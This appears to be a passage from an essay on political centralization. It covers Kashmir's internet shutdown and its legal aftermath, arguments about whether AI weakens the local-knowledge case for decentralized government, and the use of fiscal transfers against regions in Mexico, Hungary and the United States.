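| Late January 2020 | 2G data for 301 approved websites throughout the valley |
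| March 2020 | All websites, still at 2G speed |
| August 2020 | 4G in two districts |
| 5 February 2021 | 4G everywhere |

The Internet Society counts 213 days with no internet. That count runs into March 2020, so it evidently includes the weeks when people could reach only approved websites. Providers had to install firewalls to block all other sites. NDTV reported that the approved sites included search engines, banks and news, but Kashmir Observer found no newspapers among about 300 sites.

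The authorities also banned social media and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's traffic by sending it through an encrypted connection to another computer. Police registered complaints against more than 200 people for using them, according to *Kashmir's Internet Siege* (2020), a report by the Jammu Kashmir Coalition of Civil Society, a human rights group.

### The Anuradha Bhasin ruling

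Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, could not publish her Srinagar edition for two months and went to the Supreme Court. The government first claimed that its shutdown orders were privileged, then produced only samples, saying the orders changed daily. It argued that militants and people across the border could use social media to incite violence, and that a 2017 attempt to block only some sites had failed.

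In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (10 January 2020), the Supreme Court of India held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, but it did not rule on whether people have a right to internet access itself. The court required governments to publish every suspension order and to keep each one proportionate and temporary. A committee had to review each order within seven working days of the previous review. The court did not lift the Kashmir shutdown, but it told the authorities to review their own orders and to consider allowing hospital, banking and government sites.

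These rules left the decisions with officials. Under the 2017 suspension rules, a state's review committee consists of three senior civil servants from the same government that issued the order. Six days after the ruling, broadband in the valley was still limited to major institutions, according to the press freedom group CPJ (2020). The Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Jammu and Kashmir, India* describes how the administration then renewed the restrictions every few days. When three petitioners asked the Supreme Court of India (2020) to restore 4G that spring, the judges referred the question to another committee, chaired by the national government's home secretary.

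In November 2020 the national government limited each suspension order to 15 days, but officials can issue a new order when the old one expires. Maheshwari and Daka (2024), in *Curtains over Connectivity*, report 428 shutdowns in India between 2020 and 2024, and find that most of the state governments responsible were still not following the court's rule that they publish their orders. The ruling gave Indians better grounds for suing over a shutdown, but it did little to shorten the one in Kashmir.

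### What the shutdown cost

The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce estimated that the valley lost 178.78 billion rupees (about 2.5 billion dollars) in the first four months. Business Standard's *Kashmir economy suffered loss of Rs 17,878 cr in 4 months* reports that the Chamber based its estimate on the state's 2017–18 output, counting only the valley's ten districts, which have 55 percent of the population, and assuming 120 days of disruption. This method cannot separate the effects of the communications cut from those of the curfew, protest strikes or the order for tourists to leave.

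The Chamber's figure for jobs is even less certain. Others quote it as saying half a million people lost work, but the job losses Kashmir Despatch lists for services, agriculture and industry total 222,500, even though those three sectors account for all of the estimated output loss. The Chamber represents businesses that wanted relief, and *Economics of Kashmir Conflict* warns that data on the region's economy are scarce. The losses were clearly large, but their size is not known to within a billion.

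Visits to some hospitals fell by as much as 38 percent in August 2019, according to the Coalition's report, summarized in Greater Kashmir's *5 lakh jobs lost due to internet siege since Aug last year*. Patients may have stayed away because of roadblocks, or because they could not call an ambulance. An MRI scanner at a Srinagar hospital kept developing faults because technicians could not update its software without an internet connection (People's Archive of Rural India's *Kashmir's Internet Siege*). By August 2020, students had gone a full year without attending classes. The pandemic would have closed schools for part of that year anyway, but pupils elsewhere in India could at least try to follow video lessons, while Kashmir's 2G connections were too slow for video.

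### The government's case

The government argued that Article 370 had kept Kashmiris apart from the rest of India and denied them rights that other Indians had. Its lawyer told the Supreme Court that 106 beneficial national laws now applied in Kashmir. It also promised investment, since outsiders could now buy land. Its best evidence on security is that the weeks after 5 August were much less deadly than many people had feared. By comparison, more than 80 people died in the protests that followed the killing of a popular militant by security forces in 2016.

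Deaths in militant violence fell from more than 400 in 2018 to fewer than 150 in 2024. They kept falling after fast internet returned in 2021, so the internet shutdown cannot be the main reason. The region remained unsafe, and in April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near the resort of Pahalgam. India and Pakistan fought a brief conflict in May. The government has announced investment proposals worth many times what companies have actually spent.

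Integration is harder to assess. It is legally complete, but the government carried it out while the region's politicians were in detention and its people could not phone one another. The government therefore never learned whether they would have agreed, and it evidently did not expect them to.

### Shutdown, filter or monitoring

Resistance depends on people expecting others to join in. A communications shutdown weakens that expectation because people cannot find out whether a protest is happening, where to meet, or whether their leaders are free. Researcher Jan Rydzak found in 2019 that violence in India tended to increase during shutdowns, apparently because peaceful protest needs more coordination than a riot.

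A communications shutdown harms the region more than the center. Jammu and Kashmir produced less than one percent of India's output and relied on the center for much of its budget, so its losses put little pressure on Delhi. Delhi did not depend on the region's taxes as the Duke of Alba had depended on Holland's. But a shutdown also creates problems for the center by halting online government services, depriving police of messages they could have read, and producing orders that people can challenge in court.

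A list of approved sites is somewhat cheaper, because banks and universities can keep working. The list needs constant updating, and determined users find ways around it. In late December 2025 the authorities banned VPNs for two months in nine districts. Enforcing the ban took many local police, who stopped people in the street and checked their phones. According to Article 14's *A VPN Ban, Vanishing Work* (2026), even this narrower ban disrupted the work of young people who earned their living online.

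Monitoring leaves people connected and can show the center who is organizing. It used to be limited mainly by the number of people needed to read what was collected. AI can sort public posts in Urdu or Kashmiri, match faces and flag unusual traffic with far fewer staff, although it cannot read an encrypted message unless someone gets into the phone. Monitoring of this kind would do little visible damage to business and might leave no published order for an editor to challenge, which would make everyday control easier for the center.

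InternetShutdowns.in counts 116 shutdowns in the territory in 2020, two in 2024, 11 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. Better surveillance might explain part of the fall since 2020, but so might less unrest, and nobody has shown that AI is responsible. In an emergency, a government may still prefer a shutdown because it works within hours and doesn't require knowing whom to watch.

### An elected government without the police

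In Jammu and Kashmir's election of September and October 2024, the National Conference, which had opposed the 2019 changes, won 42 of the 90 elected seats. Its leader, Omar Abdullah, became chief minister on 16 October. The 2019 law keeps police and public order under the centrally appointed lieutenant governor. Abdullah complained in November 2026 that people blame his government for security failures it cannot control (Deccan Chronicle's *Don't Keep Us In The Dark, Don't Humiliate Us* (2026)).

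The elected government can speak for Kashmiris but has little power to refuse. In September 2026 Abdullah asked the assembly to pass a resolution calling for full statehood, which only parliament can restore (Wani, 2026, *CM Omar Abdullah moves resolution in Assembly on full restoration of statehood*). In early December, three years after the Supreme Court accepted the central government's promise to restore statehood, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that the home minister, Amit Shah, was still saying it would come at the "appropriate time".

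## Local knowledge as a reason for decentralized government

India's government could end Kashmir's autonomy without knowing much about Kashmir, but governing a region well takes more knowledge. An old argument for decentralized government holds that officials in a distant capital can never know enough to govern well. AI that reads records in bulk challenges that argument.

### Knowledge on the spot

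The best-known version of the argument was about economic planning rather than provincial government. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not compare ways of producing things, because without private owners there would be no market prices for machines and materials. Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), asked instead how the board would learn the facts it needed.

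1. Good decisions depend on knowing local and often passing circumstances.
2. That knowledge is scattered among many people, and much of it is tacit, meaning that they cannot easily write it down or pass it on.
3. A central authority therefore cannot gather it all, or process it in time to use it.
4. So the people on the spot should make the decisions.

Hayek gives the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper has to know which ships have room now, and by next month that knowledge is useless. If nothing ever changed, a planner could collect the facts once and follow the same plan for years. Statistics cannot replace this knowledge, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

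People on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economize without having to learn why. Governments have no equivalent signal. A province cannot learn from prices how many hospital beds to keep ready for an epidemic in a neighboring province. A provincial government is also itself a central authority, in Guangdong's case over more than 100 million people. Hayek's argument therefore strongly favors leaving decisions to shopkeepers and shippers, but only somewhat favors a governor over a president.

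### The theorem and its uniform center

Public finance economists have a more precise argument for local government, the decentralization theorem, which Wallace Oates published in 1972. It applies to services that benefit only one area's residents and cost the same whether the local or central government provides them. If each local government provides the amount that suits its own residents, the country is at least as well off as it would be if the central government provided any single amount everywhere.

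Suppose one town wants two clinics and another town of the same size wants six. A center that treats them alike might build four in each. The first town then pays for two clinics it does not want, and the second lacks two that it wants. Local governments would build two and six. But a center that was free to build two and six would do just as well, so the theorem depends on the assumption that the center provides the same service everywhere.

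Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two reasons to expect central governments to provide uniform services. A central agency finds it hard to learn what people in each place want, and even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it difficult to give some places more than others. AI could make local preferences easier to learn, but it would do little to reduce the political pressure.

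In 2003, Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped the assumption that central provision is uniform. In their model, summarized in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart 2024), each of two regions elects a representative to a central legislature. In one version, the legislature picks one of the two at random to decide for both regions. If a service has no benefits outside the region that receives it, the chosen representative provides none to the other region. Local provision is therefore still better when few benefits cross the border, and central provision is better when many do. This is almost the same rule as in the standard theory, but here the center fails because its legislators answer to their own regions, not because it lacks local knowledge.

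Reforms in Bolivia and Norway suggest that central governments had failed to match spending to local wants. Agrawal and colleagues report that when Bolivia gave localities larger grants and more say over investment, spending began to reflect local needs better. Spending in Norway also began to reflect local needs better after the government relaxed its rules on how localities divided their grants among services. Norway's rules had themselves kept spending from following local demand, so the result does not show whether better information in Oslo would have helped.

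### A headquarters and its managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to the local-knowledge argument for decentralization if AI that can do all the mental work people do can move that knowledge to the center. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a café chain with two branches. The parties first agree on who will own the branches. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds, and each receives an average of what they would add to the groups that could form. A manager who owns her branch could run it alone if talks broke down, so ownership raises her share and gives her more reason to learn about the neighborhood.

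The result depends on the coordination gain, λ, and local autonomy, α. The coordination gain, which is at least 1, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both branches together. Local autonomy, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the return on a manager's effort that she could get without headquarters.

As long as the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, local ownership always does better than central ownership. A branch is worth nothing without its manager's knowledge, so owning both branches would not let headquarters do anything more, and it would weaken the managers' reason to learn.

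Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can own each branch together with the knowledge that makes it useful. A manager's incentive to make an effort then contains a term of λ/6 if headquarters owns the branches, and of 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her own. The rest of her incentive is the same either way. Central ownership motivates her more if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α

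If managers can get a fifth of the return on their own (α = 0.2), centralization is better whenever coordination makes effort at least 60 percent more productive. It may also be better below this threshold, because headquarters works harder when it owns everything.

Even when knowledge can move, someone still has to process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K branches at a time. Coordination then improves only those K branches, and with similar managers centralization wins if

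λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten branches and α at 0.2, the expression in the second bracket is about 1.24. If headquarters can handle only two branches, the threshold is five times that, about 6.2, so coordination would have to make effort more than six times as productive. If headquarters can handle all ten, the threshold is 1.24, and a gain of 25 percent is enough.

| Branches that headquarters can handle, out of ten | Threshold for λ if α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.6 |
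|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 8.67 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.73 |

AI favors centralization in two ways. It turns know-how into data by digitizing archives and learning from recordings of skilled people at work. It also increases how much information a central decision-maker can process, because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up the rest.

### What firms have done so far

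The evidence Brynjolfsson and Hitzig collect comes mostly from retailing, and most of it predates capable AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each store should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. A founder said that store managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

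Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Other studies find that firms investing heavily in information technology grow larger.

The store systems are good evidence that a headquarters will take over local decisions when it has the data. The market shares are weaker evidence, because a large chain may leave its managers a lot of freedom, and mergers financed by private equity also produced large chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research whether firms that adopt AI centralize their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) predicts that they will, and that most jobs will lose autonomy as a firm's AI improves, but it presents no data to support these predictions.

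According to Agrawal and colleagues, the average share of tax revenue that goes to subnational governments has risen gradually over recent decades, in rich and poor countries alike. Computers spread through tax offices over the same period. Revenue shares are a rough measure of decentralization, since a central government can keep control while passing on the money. Still, easier access to information did not centralize public finance in the way it seems to have centralized the cookie business.

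### From shops to provinces

One reason for the difference is that a firm has a single measure of success. In the model, λ and α describe how much value people produce together, and everyone agrees on what counts as value. Residents of two provinces may disagree about whether to build a road or keep a forest, and better coordination does not settle that disagreement. Hayek noted that people's knowledge includes which of their own ends matter more to them. A central government might predict those preferences from surveys and purchases, perhaps quite accurately. But even a correct prediction of how people would vote does not give them the authority over the decision that voting does.

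The parties in the model also agree on the ownership arrangement at the start and share what it produces. Provinces often have no such choice. Putin, for example, created Russia's federal districts by decree. Dissatisfied customers of the café chain can go elsewhere, but most citizens cannot easily leave their country.

The most important difference lies in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's simplifying assumption that managers can combine with headquarters but not only with one another. That is reasonable for a café chain, but in a federation, combining without the center is the main threat that units can make, and Madison relied on it in *The Federalist* no. 46. A version of the model for governments would need to let the provinces bargain together, which would presumably raise what each could expect without the center.

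The model is still useful for comparing public services. Epidemic control and electricity grids have a large λ, because one region's mistakes spread to others. Parks and primary schools probably have a λ close to 1. A region that raises its own taxes has a higher α than one that depends on transfers. On this reasoning, better AI would centralize some services but not others, and the outcome for the same service would vary by region.

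### Knowledge that moves outward

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also bring the center's knowledge to the branches. In a franchise, the manual often already covers local routines, while headquarters holds the expertise in marketing and supply chains. A café owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without a head office. Goldfarb cites a field experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on an innovation task. He also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, if several models keep competing.

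This raises α in the model. If AI lets managers get 60 percent of the return on their own instead of 20 percent, the threshold with full processing capacity rises from 1.24 to 1.73. Whether centralization becomes more likely depends on which number grows faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge can move outward, but think coordination gains will still favor the center when branches depend heavily on one another.

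Among governments, this reply seems strongest for small units. National ministries have long had specialists in tax law, epidemiology and procurement that a poor province could not afford. AI that supplies some of this expertise would narrow the gap, since the center already has the specialists and would gain less. The reply is weaker for tasks that require seeing all the units at once, such as tracing a company's profits through several provinces. Goldfarb himself has doubts about using a model of the firm to draw conclusions about command economies, and the same caution applies to federations.

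### Planning by computer and the discovery of new things

The old debate about economic planning was partly about calculation, a problem computers have largely solved. Wassily Leontief's input-output method starts with the amount of each good wanted for final use, d, and a table, A, of the inputs needed to make one unit of each good. Total output, x, must cover both inputs and final use, so x = Ax + d. If making a ton of steel uses a fifth of a ton of steel, delivering 80 tons requires producing 100. A computer can solve the same equation for a very large number of goods at once.

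*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a computational planner with simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors. On a scale where lower is better, the planner scored 0.10 and the ordinary market 0.31. But the planner received the table of inputs, which the firms in the market did not use. The simulation therefore gave the planner much of the information that Hayek said no planner would be given. In a typical run, about 41 percent of sectors had no firm. The program also fixed the planner's score for rights violations at zero. Fernández Salguero concludes that the design favors the planner and that the result does not show planning to be better.

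The simulation also left out discovery, since its firms could not invent products or find new ways of making old ones. Some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts, so it cannot be collected in advance. Governments also learn from action. Binzhou's officials learned that open borders would raise their revenue partly by watching the prefecture next door, and nobody could have learned this from Binzhou's own accounts. Economists call this kind of learning between governments laboratory federalism, a topic of Oates's survey *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999). AI can predict the results of a policy from similar ones tried elsewhere, which reduces the need for trials but does not end it.

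The need to experiment gives a province only limited protection, because a center can run the experiments itself by choosing which provinces try what and stopping them when it has learned enough. When China reformed its state-owned firms in the late 1990s, Beijing gave general guidelines and encouraged local governments to try different methods. But a center cannot easily use this approach to develop a policy that it does not want to succeed.

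### Reports that mislead the ruler

Subordinates often send a ruler false information because they know what the ruler does with it. Officials who fear dismissal, for example, falsely report good harvests and no unrest. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which this problem gets worse over time. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but makes the consequences of losing power later worse. The dictator therefore values loyalty above competence in subordinates, and bad decisions become more likely.

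An AI system that learns from such reports will repeat their errors. If every county overstates its harvest by a fifth, a model trained on those figures will predict a harvest a fifth too large, perhaps with great precision. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI distorts decision-making and makes dictators more dangerous. They write that it can undermine autocracies by reinforcing "their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

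How serious this is depends on where the data come from. A ruler could use AI to catch a false harvest figure by comparing the report of a county official who wants a promotion with satellite images, bank transfers and electricity use, which do not pass through that official. AI would be less useful for learning what people think of the ruler, since those who fear punishment hide their opinions from cameras and survey-takers as well as from officials. Autocrats with good AI will therefore probably know a lot about production but rather little about whether people support them.

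Local knowledge does not protect a province from the central government. A ruler who misunderstands a province can still dismiss its governor, and misunderstanding the country may even make a reckless order more likely.

### AI in China's administration

China has gone further than most countries in setting rules for AI at every level of government. In October 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its planning commission issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). Government departments may use the models to answer the public's questions, draft documents, assist law enforcement and predict market risks. They may also use them to judge from economic data and public feedback whether a policy is working. Such judgments come close to the knowledge that Hayek thought a center could not collect.

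The guidelines also allow provinces to set up computing resources and models for the governments below them. Prefectures must follow their province's requirements, and counties should in principle use the higher level's models instead of building their own. Local governments had already been acquiring models separately. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by the state think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 models that provincial and local governments had deployed. Beijing says the change is meant to avoid waste and security risks.

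If officials follow these rules, AI will centralize power within provinces more clearly than it moves power to Beijing. Counties would lose control of their own systems and rely on platforms, datasets and computing controlled by the provinces. Central ministries are supposed to explore building specialized models and coordinate them with the provinces, which could later shift power toward Beijing.

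The guidelines describe AI as only "supportive" and warn officials against "digital formalism", which includes collecting the same data repeatedly. This warning suggests that Beijing expects some offices to feed data into the system for show. But the guidelines are rules, so they do not establish whether officials in provincial capitals now make decisions that county officials used to make.

A county could lose influence even if it still signed every order. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options can gain real authority while managers keep final approval. A county official who chooses among three responses drafted by the province's model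 is in much the same position.

### Knowledge as a hold over the center

Local knowledge can be a reason for the center to decentralize, because informed people make better decisions. It can also be a separate source of leverage over the center, because the center needs information that only local people have and they can refuse to share it. Hayek touched on both when he wrote that others can use such knowledge only if the holder makes the decision or gives "active coöperation".

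*Hayek, Local Information, and Commanding Heights*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, examines about 1,500 cases between 1999 and 2007 in which a Chinese government transferred a state-owned firm to a lower level of government. As the local knowledge argument predicts, governments were more likely to transfer firms that were farther away, especially where communication was difficult. The pattern also held for firms that the state had moved inland in the 1960s and 1970s for fear of war. Because those firms were moved for defense, it is less likely that some other feature of distant firms explains the result.

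Distance made much less difference in strategic industries under the central government, which kept control whether or not it was well informed. Lower governments could not refuse a transfer, because higher governments appointed their officials. Local knowledge influenced higher governments' decisions but did not determine them, and higher governments could reverse those decisions when communication became easier.

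A small example shows how local knowledge gives a province bargaining power. Suppose that a center and a province can together collect 100 in tax, and neither can collect anything alone. If they divide the proceeds as in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, each gets 50. Now suppose that the center obtains the province's records and, with AI, can collect 60 without its help. The province adds only 40 to what the center can collect alone, and the same method gives the center 80 and the province 20. If AI also lets the province collect 30 alone, its share rises to 35. The total is 100 in every case, and AI changes only how much each side depends on the other.

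A province that has shared its records can regain some leverage over the center, because knowledge goes out of date. A land register may stay useful for many years after the province stops sharing it, but a count of free hospital beds is worthless within days. A center that has copied a province's archives still depends on the province for information that changes quickly, unless the center's own sensors and databases supply it. Holland's deputies were right to protect their tax registers in 1572. A province today would also have to protect the continuing flow of data, and its best chance to do so is before central systems collect the data directly from citizens and firms. Local officials who enforce central decisions also have leverage that does not depend on knowledge.

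### If the center knew enough

Even if AI let a national government know every town as well as its mayor does, a good part of the case against concentrated power would survive. Hayek's argument from local knowledge is about a planner who fails while trying to use resources well. It does not address a government that wants to rob a region or jail its opposition, and such a government does more harm when it knows more.

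The representative in Besley and Coate's model already knows enough and still leaves the other region with nothing. Weingast's dilemma also remains, because a government strong enough to protect property can also take it, and an accurate list of everyone's property makes that easier. A single central government makes its mistakes everywhere at once, and without provinces that do things differently, people may not notice them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that the political danger depends less on centralization itself than on how power is made accountable. They worry that people whose decisions AI takes over will invest less in education and take less part in public life.

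If the central government could learn what the provinces know, rulers would lose their own reason to decentralize. A central government that wanted growth had a selfish motive to leave provinces alone as long as they knew things it did not, and China's provinces benefited from this for years. The remaining reasons for decentralization protect citizens and provinces from the center, so the center has little interest in acting on them. Upholding them depends on courts, elections, or subnational governments that can deter interference.

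## Regional tax bases when AI concentrates income

A province that withholds its knowledge from the center may still depend on the center for money. Its budget combines revenue it raises itself with transfers from the center. The province can spend a general transfer however it chooses, while a conditional grant pays for a stated purpose, such as school meals, and comes with rules that may have little to do with that purpose.

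Central transfers make it harder for a province to refuse the center, because the center can stop them without sending anyone there. The governor stays in office, but salaries arrive late and clinics close, so refusing hurts residents long before it hurts the center.

### How Mexico's ruling party used transfers

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico for about seventy years, until 2000, and won even in towns where most people preferred the opposition. It relied on favoring loyal places with public money, a tactic that Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast (2003) model in *Tragic Brilliance*. Local governments received on average 80 percent of their funds from higher levels of government, according to a short account from the Hoover Institution, so a town that voted for the opposition could lose a lot of money. If no other towns did the same, its vote could not change the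 national government, and it gained only a new mayor.

Weingast (2003), in *The Performance and Stability of Federalism, Mexican Style*, reports a test of the model on 1,840 of Mexico's 2,417 municipalities in 1997. Those that elected the PRI received an estimated 132 pesos per head, compared with 106 for those that elected the left-wing PRD and 95 for those that elected the conservative National Action Party (PAN). The PRI's margin of victory or defeat made no difference. PAN towns tended to be richer, which might explain part of the gap. But where the PAN held the governorship, it rewarded its own towns and punished the PRI's, so states can use money against their cities as the center does against states.

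Mexico's states gave up their taxes by agreement. Between 1947 and 1953 the central government offered them more shared revenue if they stopped levying their own taxes. Seventeen accepted. The other 14, which were on average almost three times as rich per head, stayed out until 1972. State taxes then fell from 45 percent of state revenue in the early 1970s to 3 percent after 1980.

The system failed once some towns had other sources of revenue. The debt crisis of the 1980s left the PRI with less to distribute, while trade with the United States gave northern towns a growing economy to tax. Ciudad Juárez, on the border, elected the PAN, and within a few years it went from getting about 70 percent of its funding from the state to raising over 70 percent locally. The opposition won about 3 percent of municipal races in the early 1980s and about 20 percent after 1995. As more towns defected,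 voters elsewhere had less reason to think they would be punished alone.

### Budapest

Budapest had the local revenue that Mexican towns lacked. *Distribution of the local business tax revenue in Hungary* (2026), from the national statistics office KSH, puts the capital's business tax at 498 billion forints in 2023, or 40 percent of the national total. Hungary levies a solidarity contribution on richer municipalities to help poorer ones. In 2018, when Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz still ran the city, the levy took 5 billion forints, about 3 percent of Budapest's business tax revenue. By 2025, six years after the opposition's Gergely Karácsony became mayor, it took 89 billion (about 220 million euros), or 23 percent, according to The European Correspondent's *The battle of Budapest* (2025).

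The levy was one of several measures. *Masking the Strangulation of Opposition Parties as Pandemic Response* (Kovarek and Dobos, 2023) analyzes government decrees on local transfers and argues that Fidesz used the pandemic to cut off resources to municipalities with opposition mayors. bne IntelliNews' *Budapest opposition mayor* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the government also cut the state gambling company's business tax bill by 18 billion forints.

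The government replied that the country's richest city should be able to support poorer places and that everyone had to obey the law (an official quoted in Daily News Hungary). Its case for redistribution was reasonable, since a country with so much of its tax base in one city needs some way to share it. But the need for redistribution does not explain why the city's burden rose so steeply after control of the city changed, though growth in the business tax accounts for part of the increase.

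Karácsony tried to refuse the levy by budgeting to pay the state no more than the city received from it. This failed because the Hungarian State Treasury could take the money directly from the city's bank account, even though the taxes legally belonged to Budapest. One court gave Budapest temporary protection, but another lifted it on appeal, according to Daily News Hungary's *Unexpexted court ruling*. The state also deducted the unpaid levy from the grants it owed the city. The deputies at Dordrecht in 1572, by contrast, could redirect taxes because the collectors held the cash.

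Orbán lost power in the 2026 election, and the new government of Péter Magyar's Tisza party kept the levy. It postponed most of the 2026 payments in June, but in July the Treasury took 7.5 billion forints from Budapest for an unpaid instalment from the previous December (HVG's *7,5 milliárd forintot inkasszózott az állam Budapest számlájáról* (2026)). By September the city was relying on its overdraft. The year's levy of 97.7 billion was nearly a fifth of the city's revenue, and the city had ten lawsuits under way over the levy, with claims of more than 175 billion, according to Népszava's *Budapest költségvetési kockázattá vált* (2026).

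Under an October settlement, the government gave Budapest a one-time grant of 120 billion forints. In return, the city dropped its suits over the levy and agreed to cut its 2027 running costs by 20 billion and accept a government budget supervisor (ma.hu's *120 milliárdos mentőövet kap Budapest a kormánytól* (2026)). When the state paid the grant, it deducted 90 billion for the levy, leaving the city 30 billion (Herczeg's *Megkapta a főváros a kormány 120 milliárdos támogatását* (2026)). The 2027 budget reduces the levy by 15 percent nationally and adds 50 billion for public transport in Budapest (ma.hu's *64 milliárd plusz az önkormányzatoknak, 62 milliárddal csökken a szolidaritási hozzájárulás* (2026)).

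Squeezing Budapest's finances did not stop voters from removing Orbán. A friendlier government still used Budapest's shortage of money to end the city's lawsuits and put a supervisor over its budget. A supervisor may be reasonable after a rescue, since being rescued once gives a city more reason to expect it again. But a later, hostile government could inherit both the levy and the supervisor.

### Grants that Washington withheld

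American states get about a third of their revenue from the federal government. Congress may attach conditions to this money, but they must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and the threat of losing the money must not amount to compulsion. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid funds, more than a tenth of an average state's budget, did amount to compulsion.

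Since January 2025 the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to withhold federal money without new legislation. That month the White House budget office ordered a freeze on a wide range of grants and loans. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the freeze within days. In February the judge found that agencies were still holding back some of the money. In April a judge in California barred the administration from cutting off funding to a group of cities and counties that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. In June the Rhode Island judge stopped the transportation department from requiring 20 states to help with immigration arrests to get road money.

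Maine's case moved fastest. The federal agriculture department froze funds for the state, including some that supported school meals, in a dispute over transgender athletes. Nine days later, a judge ordered the department to release the funds, and it settled in May.

Some of the withholding followed party lines, much as it had in Mexico. In October 2025 the energy department canceled about 7.6 billion dollars in grants, and all 16 affected states had voted against Trump in 2024. In January 2026 a federal judge ruling on a handful of those grants held that choosing them by how a state had voted violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That month another judge temporarily blocked a freeze on about 10 billion dollars in child care and family aid to five states led by Democrats. A December 2025 executive order had also threatened the broadband funds of states whose AI laws the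 administration disliked.

States won most of these early rulings, but their protection has gaps. In April 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the education department stop paying a set of teacher-training grants while a lawsuit by eight states continued. It reasoned that claims over canceled grants probably belong in a specialized court that mainly awards money after the fact. By the time a state wins there, it may have closed the program. Courts also can't do much when Congress itself cuts funding, as it did in July 2025 when it reduced projected Medicaid spending by about 900 billion dollars over ten years.

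### From wages to transfers

These governments used money against regions and cities without any help from AI. The worry about AI is that it could leave many more regions in the position of the Mexican towns:

1. AI shifts income from wages to profits.
2. The profits gather in a few firms and places.
3. Regions mostly tax wages, sales and property.
4. Only the center can tax mobile profits.
5. So regions come to live on transfers.

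Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, model how tax revenue changes as machines replace labor. Workers receive a fraction 1 − α of output and owners of capital receive α, so a wage tax at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of output. A 25 percent wage tax raises 15 percent of output when workers receive 60 percent of it, and 7.5 percent when they receive 30 percent. As α approaches 1, even the optimal wage tax raises almost nothing relative to output. But output would probably grow too, and if it doubled while labor's share halved, the tax would raise as much as before.

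Labor's share of income has fallen for decades. In the US nonfarm business sector, it was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nobody has shown how much of the recent fall is due to AI. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, considers a large and lasting decline highly unlikely because displaced workers will probably find other jobs. That prediction has been good for earlier machines, but it is less safe for systems that can also learn the new jobs, so a region would be unwise to rely on it.

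The concentration of profits in a few firms is easier to see. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, earned about 4 billion dollars in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 and about 120 billion in the year ending in January 2026. Such profits strengthen some regions' tax bases. California's legislative analyst attributed much of the strength in the state's 2025 income tax receipts to the AI boom, and warned that it might not last. AI could therefore give one or two regions more money to resist the central government while weakening the rest. Where the gap is wide, the central government also gains a respectable reason to take money from the rich region, as in Hungary.

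Income and general sales taxes supply roughly two thirds of the tax revenue of American states, and corporate taxes about a tenth. The federal government depends on labor even more. According to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026), payroll taxes provide about 36 percent of federal revenue and income taxes about 49 percent, and only a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment. Labor therefore supplies about three quarters of federal revenue. If AI erodes wages, the federal government could run short sooner than a state that relies on sales taxes, and it would then have less to transfer to the states.

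The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only the central government can tax what remains. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue once labor matters less, and most American states already tax consumption. They recommend taxing AI services when consumers buy them and exempting businesses, so that the tax does not discourage investment. Regions have begun to tax such services, though less carefully. Maryland extended its sales tax to data and information technology services in July 2025, at 3 percent, and Chicago raised its tax on cloud computing, which businesses also pay, to 11 percent that year. National governments are not always better placed to tax technology companies. In June 2025 Canada gave up its tax on large digital companies under pressure from the United States.

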